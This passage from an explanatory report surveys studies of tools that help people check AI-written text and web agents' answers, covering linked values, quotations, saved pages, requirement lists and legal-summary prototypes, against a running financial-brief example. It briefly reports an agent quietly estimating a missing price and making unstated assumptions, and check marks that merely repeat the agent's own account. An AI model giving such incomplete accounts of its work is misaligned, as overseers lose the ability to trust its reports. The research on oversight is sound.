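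| Cedar, net income | Net income 530 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
| Cedar, operating margin | Operating income 751 ÷ revenue 6,310 | Year to 31 December 2025 |

Birch's revenue is wrong because it covers only nine months. The plain text doesn't show this, but the column heading does, and the line for Birch's margin contains the full-year figure.

Suppose finding the line takes four of the five minutes spent on each figure, and comparing takes one. If a link cuts the search to 15 seconds, checking all nine figures takes about 11 minutes instead of 45. At 75 seconds each, checks are also worth making whenever the chance of error is above about 0.2%, rather than 0.85%.

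### Values inserted by reference

One way to create such links is to have the model write names in place of numbers. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, start with a table in which every value has a name. To give Birch's revenue, the model writes a name such as `birch.revenue.2025`, and a program replaces it with the value from the table. The number in the draft therefore always matches the entry the model named, and the software can link to that entry. The model can also write a calculation, such as operating income divided by revenue, and the result stays linked to both inputs.

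The model can still name the wrong entry, but in 20 summaries of basketball games, the now very old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right one more than 99.5% of the time. Adding links afterwards, by searching the table for a matching number, worked only 35% to 46% of the time. The same number can appear in several places, so the software has to record the source while the model is writing.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check game summaries against a table of statistics. In the faulty summaries, the researchers had replaced one number with another that differed by at most two. Links to the table cut the average checking time by 20%, and people found errors about equally often with and without them. With the links, people also felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier.

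The method needs data that is already in a table, such as the tagged figures in US companies' official filings. It also guards against errors only in the numbers, so a program can insert Birch's revenue correctly into a sentence that wrongly describes it as a record.

### Quotations that support half a sentence

For running text, the model can instead quote the passage it relied on. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every factual claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole sentence.

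Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most claims that fell short included details the quotation didn't cover. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and purpose without the week.

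Most of these details were in the sections that Opus 5 had read. When a second model searched those sections, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. But a doctor checking the answer would have had to do that search, which the quotation should have made unnecessary. Worse, a doctor in a hurry may see a real quotation and assume it supports the whole sentence. Explicitly telling the models that quotations must support every point helped most of them, though gaps remained.

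Shorter quotations are quicker to read but can omit words the reader needs to understand them. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citations of different lengths in four models. Requiring models to cite single sentences lowered the quality of support by a median of 40% compared with the best-performing length. In one case, the cited sentence described a family relationship but no longer named the person. Similarly, a revenue figure quoted without its column heading lacks the context needed to interpret it.

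Links that only identify a web page are even less useful for checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. As the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the factual accuracy of two models' cited claims fell by about 42% on average. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicked a few and skimmed the pages would not have noticed the errors.

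### Passages, explanations and saved pages

Showing people a short piece of evidence seems to save time, but the kind of evidence matters a lot. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check facts that a model had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the fact, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the fact.

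Checking an agent's work on the web is harder because an ordinary link may not reopen the page as the agent saw it. If the agent filtered flats by location and sorted them by price, the link may lead to an unfiltered list. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded tasks in which agents visited about five pages on average, only two of which mattered for the answer. Their tool of the same name uses a model to pick out those pages, then reopens them with the filters and search terms in place and the evidence highlighted. It found 86% of the pages that mattered.

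Fourteen people then did four tasks with HANSEL and four with ordinary links and logs. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer to each task.

| Help for the checker | Time per check | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linked values in game summaries | 20% less | No difference |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 s, against 45.8 s with the full article | 81%, against 74% |
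| A model's explanation | 25.4 s, against 45.8 s with the full article | 41%, against 74% |
| Saved web pages (HANSEL) | 130 s, against 168 s with links and logs | 68%, against 61% |

The percentages for paragraphs and explanations are approximate, because they are calculated from the overall accuracy that Irons and colleagues report and how often people accepted an answer. For HANSEL, "caught" means the participant also found the right answer. The overall difference in accuracy between HANSEL and the ordinary links could easily be due to chance.

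The explanations saved the most time but also hurt error detection the most. People who read them caught fewer than half of the wrong facts, yet were as confident as everyone else. The test was harsh on explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants thought it was checking the answers. Still, readers can simply accept an explanation's conclusion, whereas with a paragraph they have to make the comparison themselves.

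Showing three paragraphs looks like the best compromise. Part of the good score may come from readers being more suspicious in general, though, since they also rejected about 16% of the correct facts, compared with 9% for those who had the full article. They also seemed to do less well on facts that summarised several parts of an article, which three paragraphs may not cover.

HANSEL saved time largely because participants stopped repeating the agent's work. With ordinary links and logs, they often redid the search in their own browser. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, much more than their accuracy did.

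Excluding the explanations, the savings range from 20% to 28%. That would be 9 to 13 minutes of the 45-minute comparison, far less than the 34 minutes calculated above. The sources in these tests were short, so there was less searching to save. The savings should be larger for a 200-page filing, but none of the tests used one.

### Marked changes

The analyst may have to recheck the whole draft after each regeneration, because a model can make many changes. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared human editors with language models asked to make Wikipedia text more neutral. On average, the models made 13.9 changes and the editors made 3.8. The models removed most of what the editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't.

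Software can compare two versions of a brief and mark the differences. If the new version differs from a checked one in only one figure, the analyst needs five minutes instead of 45, provided the first check was sound. This saving is calculated, and a timed test might show a smaller one.

*Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes a text editor that presents a model's edits one by one for the writer to accept or reject. The editor warns the writer when an edit adds information that wasn't in the document, because a model may be able to detect that a statement is new even if it can't verify that it is true. The writer can then click a button for suggested web searches. A separate view highlights all the machine-written text the writer has accepted, so a manager could see which sentences came from the model.

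Marked edits show a checker where the text changed, but not which unchanged sentences a correction has made false. For example, correcting one company's profit figure can mean that another sentence now names the wrong company as the most profitable.

### Lists of requirements and assumptions

A link helps the analyst check a figure, but they may not think to ask whether it is the right kind of figure. A list of requirements and assumptions reminds them to ask. For the brief, the requirements might be "full-year figures" and "margins under standard accounting rules", and an assumption might be "last year means each company's own financial year".

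In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) developed such a display over three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web while the user watches or does something else. It logs each step with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

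The log contained the evidence for many of these errors, but participants found it long and repetitive. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, apparently because getting the residents' price required ticking a box. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that the family lived in the state.

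The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. The *flowchart* showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The *citation* design explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The *specification* design listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
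|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not how badly the agent carried out one step. People using the specification caught the most errors but took the longest, partly because they felt lost without the steps and went back to the full log. However, each design had its own three tasks, so people may have caught more errors with the specification because its tasks were easier.

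For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the log. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking it opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary log for the other four.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
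| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Time per judgement, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the percentages and average ratings in the paper. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, so the small rise in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

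When people caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster, a standardised effect of −0.65, or about two thirds of the usual spread in times. Over all judgements, they saved only 12 seconds, an effect of −0.29. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the true saving could be nothing.

The rise in confidence among people who missed an error had an effect size of 0.85, and its interval only just excludes zero. The green ticks may have caused the rise, and one participant said that a tick leaves no room for doubt. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

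Studies with 12 people are good at revealing problems. In the first one, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, and didn't notice that there were only two. One case is enough to show that a log can mislead, but not how often it does. Small studies are much worse at measuring improvement. Even if the new interface raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 70%, a test with 24 wrong answers per interface would usually fail to detect the improvement. Lists written by a fully automatic version would also contain mistakes that the hand-written ones didn't.

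A list of assumptions still seems useful to the analyst, because it takes a minute to read and covers things that links don't. Check marks that only repeat the model's own account are harder to justify.

### Suggested repairs

Instant repairs would save little time on the brief, but they could stop people from leaving errors in place because fixing them is too much effort. In longer documents, fixing errors can be most of the work.

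HANSEL lets people fix some errors where they find them. In one task, an agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can change the location on the saved page and see the right answer without starting the search again.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers checking AI summaries of depositions, the sworn testimony witnesses give before trial. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. A model first extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and the lawyer can choose which missing facts to add.

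The prototype also rates the summary's citations. One summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The prototype suggests changes and leaves the editing to the lawyer. A second screen shows two summaries side by side and colours the facts they share, the facts only one contains and the facts both leave out.

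This list is better than a link for finding omissions because it starts from the testimony instead of the summary. But it includes only the facts the model extracted, so it won't show a fact as missing if the model overlooked it in the transcript. Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the design but don't test it on lawyers, so any time savings are unproven.

### Showing the evidence before the answer

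Another prototype, *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), changes the order in which food scientists see information. The researchers first watched five people use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The participants tended to read the answer and then look for entries that agreed with it, and some stopped after checking a couple.

VArify therefore shows users a summary of the evidence, and they have to tick a box to confirm they have reviewed it before the answer appears. The evidence comes from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Users start with broad groups of links, open them to see single links, and can then read the sentence from which a link was extracted. They can also remove evidence or correct the search and ask for a new answer.

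Six people with food-science experience tried it. One wondered why a question about heart disease had returned so little and found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After correcting the term, the participant got more relevant evidence. But two participants sometimes overlooked the box, and one of them found the delay confusing.

Lee, Lam and colleagues didn't time anyone or compare VArify with another system, and they don't claim that it improves checking. Making people look at evidence first may reduce the influence of a confident answer, but it adds a step to every question. A model generates the evidence summary and can leave things out.

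### What a source link can't reveal

Each link starts from something in the draft, so even if every citation is accurate, the links can't show what the draft leaves out. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) illustrates this with a summary of 60 news articles, half on business and half on science. The software places similar articles close together on a map and puts each sentence of the summary near its sources. All the sentences appear on the business side, and none are near the 26 articles about dark matter and experimental jet engines.

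The brief draws on only three filings, so the analyst would need just a short list of things that often distort results, such as asset sales, lawsuits and changes in accounting, rather than a map. The analyst would search each filing for them, even if the draft didn't mention them.

A link can also lead to an unsuitable source. One of the food scientists was surprised to read that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The database did list curcumin in blueberries, so the evidence matched the claim. But the paper behind that entry described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. It took some knowledge of food to find the claim odd enough to look up. An analyst could face the same problem with a company that has since restated its accounts, because the link would open the right line of an outdated filing.

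The hardest case is a true statement that misleads. The brief calls Alder the most profitable company, and Alder has the highest operating margin. But Cedar keeps 8.4% of its revenue as net income and Alder only 7.9%, so a manager who cares about final profit would draw the wrong conclusion. If Birch's net income includes the sale of a factory, the net income figure is also correct and links to the right line, but it is a poor guide to next year's income.

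Lee, Lam and colleagues point out that some gaps are invisible. If the system didn't retrieve the sale of Birch's factory, for example, a checker who doesn't know about the sale will see nothing wrong on the screen. A colleague who has followed the company for years may remember it when they read the figure, with or without a link.
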